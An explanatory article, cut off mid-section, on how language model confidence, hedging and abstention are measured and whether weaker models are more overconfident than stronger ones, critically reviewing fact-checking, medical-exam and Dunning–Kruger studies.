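# Language model confidence by capability level: confident wrong answers in weak models and hedged correct answers in strong ones

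## What confidence, hedging and calibration mean for a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that write text one small piece at a time. Their answers range in tone from certain to doubtful, and the tone need not match the quality of the answer. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, one model might wrongly reply "The capital of Australia is Sydney," while another might correctly reply "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not completely sure."

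Several studies report that weaker models express high confidence in wrong answers, while stronger models are right more often but hedge. If so, hedging might be a sign of a better model, or even a more honest one.

Testing the claim takes care because researchers use "confidence" for at least four different measurements, and the same answer can score high on one and low on another.

### Four measurements with one name

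Token probability comes from inside the model. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers would then always look doubtful, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, use this form for an answer of $n$ tokens to a question $x$:

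$$c_{\text{token}} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big)^{1/n}$$

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of 0.6, the square root of their product, 0.36. Multiple-choice tests are simpler because the researcher can use the probability of the letter that the model picks.

Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the claim is to be true. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Each word follows naturally from the ones before it, so the token probabilities can be high even though the sentence is false.

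The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) collected answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets. They then measured the token probability of each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the original prompt, which had also asked for a confidence figure. The same answers averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The first measurement was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, which made the models look underconfident, while the second was above accuracy in all 20, which made them look overconfident.

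Confidence is also harder to measure in models that reason in writing before they answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the probability that it then picks C is no longer a fair measure of whether C is right.

Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when asked how sure it is. Michael and colleagues asked models for a number from 0 to 1 that was "an honest reflection" of how likely the answer was to be correct. Such a figure has the advantage of referring to the claim rather than its wording, but it is also generated text and reflects habits in the text that models learn from. Xiong and colleagues found that the figures were mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and suggested that models may be imitating the way people talk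 about confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, still found mostly high figures when they sampled three open reasoning models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated figures were below 0.5, and those given for wrong answers were also concentrated at the top of the range.

The usefulness of such a figure can depend on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in several formats. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. The researchers also offered them a bet that added one point for a right answer, subtracted two for a wrong one, and left the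 score unchanged for a pass. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering scores $p - 2(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ exceeds two thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore always answer. On the questions where they had stated 90 or more, the models passed 26.8% of the time, and across all questions the stated figure and the choice to answer had a rank correlation of about −0.07. The largest of these models has only 7 billion parameters, so bigger ones may well be more consistent.

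Hedges are words such as "probably", "might" or "I think" that weaken an answer while still giving one. Ordinary chatbot users see these words rather than percentages, which few people ask for. To compare hedges, researchers have to convert them into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual ways to do this: people assign a value to each phrase, researchers fit the values on a small set of test questions, or another language model scores how sure the answer sounds. The resulting numbers are always somewhat imprecise because readers take different amounts of certainty from the same phrase. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own use of averaged human ratings.

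The same hedge can also stand for different degrees of confidence within a single model, for example when the model says "probably" about history and about arithmetic. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) took sentences in which a model had used a given hedge, sampled further answers to the same question, and recorded the share that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged these shares to estimate the model's internal confidence when it used that hedge on that test. Across 13 models, the averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when applied to new questions from the same test, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different test.

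Whether a model was asked to hedge also matters. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) counted unprompted hedges and found them in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so about three-quarters of wrong answers had no hedge. Tao and colleagues prompted 80 models to express uncertainty in words as well as numbers, and the hedges performed better on average than either stated confidence or token probability. The prompting may account for some of the difference between the studies, though their questions also differed. The scoring in Tao and colleagues' study inflates the small models' results, because these models often ignored the instructions and the judging model scored such replies as very uncertain. Many of those replies were wrong anyway, so a failure to follow instructions could count as well-placed doubt.

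Abstention means declining to answer, or replying "I don't know". Whether a model abstains depends on its confidence and on the threshold below which it declines, and these can vary separately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it got 63.7% right. When they added a fifth option, to decline, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined 56.6%. Its coverage, the share of questions it answered, was 43.4%. Its selective accuracy, the accuracy among those answers alone, was 69.1%, a modest gain given that it declined more than half the questions. From its choices, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, measured by token probabilities that they had rescaled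 to fit accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence partly determines whether a model abstains. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they isolated a pattern of internal activity that separates high-confidence from low-confidence questions, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. Abstention also depends on how much confidence a model requires before answering, so a model that abstains often may be very unsure or may just have a high threshold. Abstention rates in the four main models ranged from 27% to 82%, and the researchers left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time. They also encouraged caution by telling the models that some questions might have no correct option, when in fact all of them did.

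Measures of a model's confidence can therefore disagree. Kumaran and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between token probability and stated confidence, and each improved predictions of abstention even when the other was already included. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 cases in which a model replied with "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had no rule for scoring such replies. The number is small, but a study of stated confidence that excludes these replies can lose some of the hedges that the claim is about.

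### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can judge any confidence signal by its calibration, meaning whether its level matches how often the model is right, and by its discrimination, meaning whether it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers $n$ questions. Write $c_i$ for its confidence in answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence $p$,

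$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

so that of the answers it gives at 70%, 70% are right. The simplest summary of a failure is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

The gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, so a negative gap means underconfidence. Across eleven models from 2024 and 2025 and six sets of questions, Michael and colleagues found mean stated confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, a gap of 9 points. The gap can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a model that states 90% confidence on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and gets 70% right in both halves, has a gap of zero.

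Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents the cancelling. The researcher sorts the answers by confidence into groups, or bins, $B_1, \dots, B_M$, takes the distance between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these distances in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The model just described has an ECE of 0.20. ECE is often computed with ten bins, but that number is a convention, and changing it can change the result. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, add that an estimate from a finite set of questions can be biased and highly variable, and will probably be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. A small difference in ECE between two models therefore means little without a confidence interval around it.

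The Brier score does without bins and takes the squared distance for each answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a model that always states 50% gets 0.25. If all the answers in a bin share one confidence value, the score splits exactly:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\big)^2 - \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\big(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{acc}\big)^2 + \text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$$

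The first sum measures miscalibration. The subtracted sum, called resolution, grows as accuracy differs more between bins, so the score improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The remaining term, $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$, depends only on accuracy. The Brier score therefore depends on both the quality of a model's confidence and its accuracy, which makes it hard to use for comparing confidence between models that differ in accuracy.

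The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains it as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting twenty points from every score might fix a model's calibration but would not change its AUROC. The unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence* had an AUROC of 0.56.

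Both properties compare a model's confidence with the truth of its answers. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) uses the term faithfulness for a separate comparison, whether a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty. Faithfulness bears more directly on honesty.

### Three models, 100 questions

An example with invented numbers shows how these measures can differ. Model W, the weak one, gets 40 of 100 questions right and always states 90% confidence. Model S, the strong one, gets 80 right. It states 90% confidence on 40 questions and gets 38 of them right. On the other 60 questions, it states 60% and gets 42 right. Model C gets 40 right, like W, but always states 40%.

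| | Model W | Model S | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 72% | 40% |
| Overconfidence gap | +50 points | −8 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.49 | 0.152 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |

All of W's answers fall into one bin, where its confidence is 50 points above its accuracy, so its ECE is 0.50. Each of its 40 right answers adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each of its 60 wrong ones adds 0.81, for an average of 0.49. S's confidence is 5 points too low in one bin and 10 points too low in the other, so its ECE is $0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.10 = 0.08$. Pairing each of S's right answers with each of its wrong ones gives $80 \times 20 = 1{,}600$ pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in $38 \times 18 = 684$ of them, and the two tie in $38 \times 2 + 42 \times 18 = 832$. Counting each tie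 as half gives an AUROC of $1{,}100 / 1{,}600$, or about 0.69.

W and S fit the reported pattern. S is right twice as often as W but less confident on average, and it gives more than half of its right answers (42 of 80) at 60% confidence, in the tone of "probably". Among S's own answers, the hedged ones are less accurate than the confident ones, at 70% right against 95%. When the two models' answers are pooled, the hedged ones are more accurate, because they are still 70% right while only 78 of the 140 answers given at 90% confidence are right (56%). In the pool, a hedge is a clue to which model wrote the answer. A reader who already knows which model wrote it has more reason to doubt a hedged answer than a confident one.

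S has a much better Brier score than W, but a model with S's accuracy that stated 80% every time would score 0.16, so S gains only 0.008 by varying its confidence. Its resolution is 0.015, but its underconfidence cancels nearly half of that.

C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about which of its answers are right. Someone who accepts only the answers that S gives at 90% confidence gets 40 answers with 95% accuracy, whereas no cut-off improves the accuracy of the answers accepted from C. Wang and colleagues and *CALIBER* (2026) both warn of this case in theory, and a similar case has occurred in practice. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated confidence with an internal confidence score in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as input. On clean images, the two signals were indistinguishable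 in plots of confidence against accuracy, because the model was nearly always right and nearly always confident. But the AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal score.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this on 842 questions. After calibration for each model and test, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), but only half the resolution and a worse Brier score. Across the 80 models of Tao and colleagues, the ECE and AUROC of hedges were nearly uncorrelated. A report that stronger models are "better calibrated" therefore does not show whether their confidence helps anyone spot a mistake.

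### What "more capable" means

S is more capable than W in the sense that it gets more of these 100 questions right. Studies of confidence also use "capable" in other senses, and results for one sense do not always hold for another.

Capability often means size, measured by the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. This works reasonably well within a family of models with similar training. In the Qwen3 series, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, Tao and colleagues found that larger models generally had better calibration and discrimination, though the gains levelled off among the largest models. Size is a less reliable measure outside such families, and even the parameter count can be ambiguous, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. Its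 hedges had better calibration and discrimination than those of Qwen3-32B, which uses all its parameters for every token. The two models are about the same size by total parameters, but Qwen3-32B is about ten times larger by active parameters.

Capability can also mean accuracy on a particular test, which depends on the test as well as the model. Michael and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same SAT reading questions, and both got 98.8% right. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, Sonnet 4 got 45% and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 97%. A more accurate model is not always better calibrated. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B-A22B in its reasoning mode scored 67%, about 15 points below GPT-4.1. Its confidence was still among the best by all three of their methods, while GPT-4.1 was poorly calibrated.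 Accuracy also directly affects the overconfidence gap, which is stated confidence minus accuracy. If every model stated 90% confidence on every question, the gap would shrink point for point as accuracy rose, even though no model had become more cautious.

A general index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, is closest to what people usually mean by a strong model. But it may rise because of gains in programming or mathematics, which matter little to someone asking about capital cities. The choice between an index and accuracy on the test itself can change the reading of the same data. Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval, a task in which a model estimates a person's age at death and gives the probability that the estimate is within a given number of years of the truth. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models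 scored between 53% and 55%. Their mean confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3, an older model from the same company. These two are equally accurate on LifeEval, so capability in that sense cannot explain the difference in confidence. But Sonnet 4 is clearly the stronger model by general standing, so the same figures look like a case of the stronger model being less sure.

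## Studies that find weak models surer and strong models more hesitant

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 report that weaker models are more confident than stronger ones. The first two tested models released in 2023 and 2024, several generations behind those in use at the end of 2026, and the third tested models from 2025. Two of the studies compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overestimate how well they do it. Part of that effect may be a statistical artefact.

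### Fact-checking in 47 languages

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers at 174 organisations had rated true or false. The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama-2, two models from Mistral, and four from OpenAI: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers.

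The researchers used four prompts. Three added "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" to the claim, in the claim's language, to imitate ordinary users. The fourth was in English and told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and to reply with "True", "False" or "Other". Because of the cost, the researchers tested o1-preview with only the fourth.

Two annotators read each reply to the everyday prompts and labelled it True or False if it gave an unequivocal verdict, and Other if it did not. Qazi and colleagues call the share of replies with an unequivocal verdict the "certainty rate", another name for coverage, and treat it as the model's confidence. They chose this measure because they considered stated confidence unreliable and token probabilities unsuitable for free text.

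The smallest model, Llama-2-7B, gave a verdict on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o gave a verdict on as few as 38% of claims, and up to 89% of its verdicts were right. The 88% and 38% figures both come from the fact-checker prompt. If the accuracy figures do too, Llama-2-7B gave about 2,650 right verdicts and nearly 1,800 wrong ones, while GPT-4o gave about 1,700 right verdicts and 200 wrong ones and left about 3,100 claims undecided.

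An accuracy of 60% is little better than replying "false" every time, which would have scored 59% because 59% of the claims were false. The comparison is approximate, since Llama-2-7B skipped some claims and the claims it answered may have had a different mix of true and false. The excess of false claims probably does not explain the difference between models, though. Qazi and colleagues repeated the test with the fact-checker prompt on 2,112 newer claims, half of them true, and again found the smaller models more decisive and less accurate.

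Selective accuracy can also overstate how much a hesitant model knows, because the model may be answering only the easy claims. The researchers therefore compared the models using only the claims on which every model had given a verdict, and the more hesitant models were still more accurate. This is good evidence that the strong models knew more, but it comes from only 333 to 846 of the 5,000 claims, depending on the prompt.

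### Hedges counted as non-answers

The evidence on hedging is weaker because of how the annotators labelled it. Any reply with a word such as "probably", "possibly" or "likely" went into Other, along with refusals, partial verdicts and irrelevant replies. Three replies from Llama-2-70B, which the researchers give as examples, show how much the label covers:

- Asked about a South African claim on infrastructure spending, the model replied that it was "likely TRUE".
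- Asked whether the American politician Adam Schiff had been arrested, it replied that it knew of no credible sources for this and recommended checking.
- Asked whether a photo showed two named men together, it replied that it could not access images.

The first two replies lean towards a verdict, so they can be checked for accuracy. The third does not, and it is the only sensible reply to a question about a photo that the model has not seen. A model that answers "true" or "false" there is guessing, so some of the strong models' low coverage may come from identifying claims that were impossible to check rather than from uncertainty about facts.

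Since all three count as Other, neither coverage nor selective accuracy shows whether a model's hedges leaned towards the truth. Qazi and colleagues write that larger models "hedge responses even when correct", but they scored no hedged reply as correct or incorrect. If all of GPT-4o's roughly 3,100 undecided replies had leaned one way or the other, and 80% had leaned the right way, it would have been right on about 83% of all claims, counting hedged answers. That would fit the description "hedged but correct". If only half had leaned the right way, the figure would be 65%, and the hedges would be no better than chance.

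The supplement's breakdown of errors comes closest to an answer. It counts Other replies to true and false claims separately and shows more for false claims. The supplement suggests that models have trouble with conflicting information about debunked stories. The main set had 2,967 false claims and 2,033 true ones, although the supplement describes them as evenly distributed and rules out imbalance as an explanation. A model that gave Other replies at the same rate for both kinds of claim would therefore still produce about 46% more of them for false claims. The breakdown also does not record which way each reply leaned.

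Translation adds some noise to the labels. About 65% of the claims were not in English, and for the everyday prompts the annotators read Google's English translations of the replies to these claims. If a translation dropped or added a hedge, the label would have changed. Still, the annotators agreed well with each other, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect).

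Two of the study's comparisons also make hesitation look better or worse than it is. One is "abstention-friendly accuracy", the share of claims on which a model was either right or replied "Other". This is a reasonable measure of how rarely a model misleads people, but a model that replied "Other" to everything would score 100%, so a higher score doesn't confirm that hesitant models judge their own knowledge better.

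The other comparison plots selective accuracy as a model's actual ability and coverage as its perceived ability. By this measure, GPT-4o underestimates itself because its coverage (38%) is far below its selective accuracy (89%). However, selective accuracy counts only the claims on which a model gives a verdict, so a gap between the two does not by itself show underconfidence. A model that knows the answer to 40% of the claims, has no idea about the rest, and gives a verdict only on those it knows would have 40% coverage and 100% selective accuracy, even though it judged its own knowledge perfectly. Low coverage indicates underconfidence only if the model would also have been right on many of the claims it left undecided, and the study has no figure for that.

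Some indirect evidence suggests that the strong models withheld verdicts on claims they were more likely to get wrong. Qazi and colleagues compared 1,000 claims relevant to the Global North, roughly the richer countries, with 1,000 relevant to the Global South, which the models' training data probably covered less. GPT-4o gave verdicts on 509 of the northern claims and only 224 of the southern ones, with no significant drop in selective accuracy. Llama-2-7B gave verdicts on 958 and 872, and its selective accuracy did drop significantly. Mistral-7B's coverage hardly changed, at 984 and 979. GPT-4o therefore seems to have withheld more verdicts where its training data was thinner, although a moderate drop in accuracy would be hard to detect in 224 answers.

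### Size, maker and prompt

Qazi and colleagues put all four OpenAI models in their large group, and all three models in their small group came from Meta or Mistral. A difference between the groups could therefore come from size or from how each company trains its models. The supplement lists the number of verdicts for each model and prompt, so readers can compare models from the same company.

| Model | Maker | Coverage, average of three everyday prompts | Coverage, fact-checker prompt |
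|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Meta | 69% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B | Meta | 69% | 88% |
| Llama-2-70B | Meta | 55% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral | 51% | 98% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 42% | 38% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | not tested | 72% |

The pattern partly holds within Llama-2. The 7B and 13B models committed to an answer equally often, and the 70B model did so less often, whichever prompt was used. This is the study's cleanest comparison because the three models belong to one series.

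Mistral's two models had almost the same coverage on everyday prompts but differed greatly on the fact-checker prompt, and that difference is hard to interpret as confidence. Models were told to answer "True" or "False" only when "absolutely certain", which should have lowered coverage, but Mistral-7B's rose from 51% to 98%. It may have followed the required output format but not the condition attached to it, in which case the 98% measures how well a small model follows instructions. The same may be true of the 88% for Llama-2-7B in the headline comparison. On the prompt "Is this false?", Mistral-7B's coverage was 40%, slightly below GPT-4o's 44%.

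Coverage does not decline steadily across OpenAI's models either. With the fact-checker prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had nearly equal coverage, but o1-preview committed to an answer almost twice as often as GPT-4o. Its selective accuracy was 84%, and it did not differ significantly in accuracy from GPT-4o on the claims that both answered. Qazi and colleagues treat o1-preview as an exception and suggest that better reasoning can narrow the gap between accuracy and confidence. If they are right, the hesitation of GPT-4 and GPT-4o was specific to their generation of models rather than a general result of greater capability.

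The results also varied by language. On everyday prompts, GPT-4o gave verdicts on 57% of English claims, 41% of Portuguese ones and 30% of Hindi ones, while Llama-2-7B gave verdicts on 79%, 82% and 45%. The gap between the models was much smaller in English than in Portuguese, so an English-speaking user would have noticed less of a difference than the overall averages suggest.

### Stated confidence on medical exams

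Coverage mixes confidence with willingness to answer. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, avoided this by requiring both an answer and a confidence score. They tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions from 2023 licensing exams in five medical specialties. They had GPT-4 reword each of the 655 original questions twice, for a total of 1,965. The rewording tests whether a model's answers stay the same when the phrasing changes, but it adds less information than 1,310 new questions would have.

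For every question, each model chose one of four options and divided 100% confidence among all four. Omar and colleagues then compared each model's accuracy with its average confidence when it was right. More accurate models tended to be less confident (correlation −0.40, p = 0.001). GPT-4o, for example, was 73.8% accurate and 63% confident on average, while Qwen2-7B, a small model from Alibaba, was 46% accurate and 75.5% confident.

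The p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. Omar and colleagues calculated the correlation using five data points per model, one for each medical specialty. These points are not independent, because a model that states high confidence in paediatrics will probably do so in surgery too. The comparison is between models, so the natural unit is the model, and there are only 12. Using each model's published overall figures, the correlation is almost the same, at about −0.43, but the p-value is about 0.17, which means that 12 unrelated pairs of numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in six.

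GPT-4 was a clear exception, with 66% accuracy and 84.1% confidence. It was the fourth most accurate model and the third most confident. Google's Gemini was the most confident, at 86.5%, and ranked in the middle for accuracy.

Comparing models from the same developer is more informative than the overall correlation, since it removes some of the differences in training.

| Weaker → stronger model | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
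|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3-70B | 48.4% → 63.4% | 80.0% → 57.3% |
| Qwen2-7B → Qwen2-72B | 46.0% → 57.8% | 75.5% → 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 → GPT-4 | 49.0% → 66.0% | 82.3% → 84.1% |
| GPT-4 → GPT-4o | 66.0% → 73.8% | 84.1% → 63.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.7% → 74.0% | 68.5% → 69.7% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the reported pattern in any of the three studies. Each compares models from the same series that differ mainly in size, and the larger model was more accurate and much less confident. Confidence fell by 23 points in Llama-3 and by 18 in Qwen2. Together with the rise in accuracy, these drops moved the overconfidence gap from +32 points to −6 in Llama-3 and from +29 to about zero in Qwen2.

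The other three rows each compare successive models from one company, and the models' training may have differed in many ways. Confidence rose slightly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, fell sharply from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and hardly changed between the two Claude models.

Even when the gap was smaller, the confidence scores were not much use for spotting errors. GPT-4o averaged 64.4% confidence on its right answers and 59.0% on its wrong ones. Omar and colleagues describe this 5.4-point difference as the largest, although their published tables show a 5.9-point difference for Llama-3-70B. If confidence scores followed a normal distribution with the reported standard deviations, GPT-4o's difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60, not far above chance. A doctor who saw 62% next to an answer would learn little about whether to trust it. Good average calibration can hide this problem. Qwen2-72B's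 mean confidence was within a tenth of a point of its accuracy, but its mean confidence on right and wrong answers differed by only 2 points.

Size may still have helped a little. Omar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers, citing as an example the two Qwen2 models, which both had differences of about 2 points. But the 72B model was more confident when it was right, and the 7B model was more confident when it was wrong. Similarly, Llama-3 8B was 0.6 points more confident when it was wrong, while Llama-3 70B was 5.9 points more confident when it was right.

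The strong models' low confidence may depend on the unusual format. A model that divides 100% among four options has to estimate how likely the other three are, whereas a model that rates only its chosen answer does not. Other medical studies that asked only about the chosen answer got much higher figures. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports typical stated confidence on American exam questions ranging from 90 for Llama 3.1-70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. The weaker model was again more confident, but 90 is still high confidence.

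GPT-4o reported much higher confidence in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* than in the study by Omar and colleagues. Its accuracy was similar, at 70% (166 of 237 questions) compared with 73.8%, but it gave a high confidence score, 8 or more, on 97.9% of the questions, including 67 of the 71 it got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Pro was more accurate, at 86%, and gave high scores slightly more often, on 98.7%. The two studies' exams differ in language, content and format, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of the difference in confidence. The results do show that GPT-4o's 63% is not a fixed property of the model, and that a more accurate model can report equally high confidence.

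### A strong model scored as a weak one

The most recent of the three studies, Ghosh and Panday's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 on four benchmarks, for 24,000 trials in all. Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, got 23.3% of the questions right with an average confidence of 95.7%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.726. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.122 and an accuracy of 75.4%. Ghosh and Panday conclude that poorly performing models are much more overconfident than better ones.

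That conclusion rests on Kimi K2 being a poor performer, and its scores are too low to be believable. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text from four options, it scored 6.6%, while random guessing would score about 25%. If the trials were divided equally, Kimi K2 answered 1,500 HellaSwag questions, and a guesser would almost always score between 21% and 29%. To score as low as Kimi K2 did, a model would have to recognise the right answer often enough to avoid it. A fault in the test is much more likely. For example, the scoring program may have checked the wrong part of Kimi K2's responses for the answer letter and marked right answers as wrong.

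The developer's own results support this explanation. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report, gives 94.6% on HellaSwag for the base model, the version not yet trained as an assistant. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the base model scored 85.1%, against 3.9% in the study by Ghosh and Panday. The developer's tests used a different set-up and showed the model five solved examples first, which usually helps but could hardly account for a difference of more than 80 points. The assistant version scored 89.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, close to the 90.1% that the same table gives for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models reported to have far outperformed it in the study.

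Ghosh and Panday may have used the later version, which reasons before it answers, but that version isn't weak either. NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists a score of 94.4% for it on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the same exam. Moonshot AI says that on hard reasoning tasks, Kimi K2 sometimes writes so much that its output is cut off. This might matter here because a reply that ended before the final answer would count as wrong. But HellaSwag questions are short and fairly easy, so a problem with reading the replies seems more likely to be the cause.

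Overconfidence is calculated as confidence minus accuracy, so an error in the measured accuracy also distorts the overconfidence. A model that is 95.7% confident and 23.3% accurate has a gap of 72 points, but if its true accuracy were 85%, the gap would be 11 points. Most of the reported effect could therefore come from marking right answers as wrong.

The confidence figures have problems of their own. Ghosh and Panday report one mean confidence of 86.0 with a standard deviation of 41.0, and another of 99.5 with a standard deviation of 16.1. Neither is possible on a scale from 0 to 100. Every value $x$ on that scale satisfies $x^2 \le 100x$, so if the mean is $m$, the mean of the squares is at most $100m$. The variance is the mean of the squares minus $m^2$, which gives

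$$\text{SD} \le \sqrt{m(100-m)}$$

The standard deviation can be at most about 35 for a mean of 86.0 and about 7 for a mean of 99.5. Either some of the recorded confidence values were outside the scale, or someone calculated the standard deviations incorrectly. Either would be a reason to check the raw data before relying on the averages.

At face value, the results for the other three models contradict the reported pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the most accurate model in the study and the most confident, at 99.5%, but that figure is weak evidence because it is one of the two with an impossible standard deviation. Still, without Kimi K2, the study contains no weak model and no evidence that stronger models hedge more.

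### What the three studies support together

The first two studies support a limited version of the claim: among models from 2023 and 2024, some of the more capable ones expressed less confidence than weaker ones. The difference also appears between sizes of the same model. Llama-2-70B committed less often than the smaller Llama-2 models in the fact-checking study, and Llama-3-70B stated lower confidence than Llama-3-8B in the medical one. Qwen2 is a third example. Two research groups found this pattern using different measures and questions, so it is less likely to be a fluke. GPT-4o was also relatively hesitant in both studies, but its high confidence on the nursing exam shows how much this can depend on the question format.

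The claim cannot be much broader, because any ranking of models by confidence depends on how confidence is measured. In the fact-checking study, GPT-4 was the most hesitant of the nine models, with a coverage (the share of claims given an unqualified verdict) of about a third. In the medical study, it was one of the most confident of the twelve, at 84%. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4, but the more obvious difference is that the medical study asked for confidence as a percentage. A model can often say that it cannot verify a claim and still give a high percentage for an exam answer.

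Neither study shows that strong models' hedged answers tend to be right. The fact-checking study did not score hedged answers, and the medical one recorded percentages instead of hedges. The study by Ghosh and Panday adds no reliable support on any of these points, so the three studies provide no good evidence of the pattern in models newer than 2024.

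## Whether confidence falls with capability or only accuracy rises

A stronger model can have a smaller overconfidence gap than a weaker one because it states lower confidence, or because it states the same confidence and gets more answers right. Only the first fits the description of strong models as hesitant. In the medical study by Omar and colleagues, the stronger of the two Llama-3 models both stated lower confidence and got more answers right. In most of the other evidence, the gap shrinks almost entirely because accuracy rises.

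### What a constant 90% would look like

Suppose that three models of increasing strength all state 90% confidence on every question.

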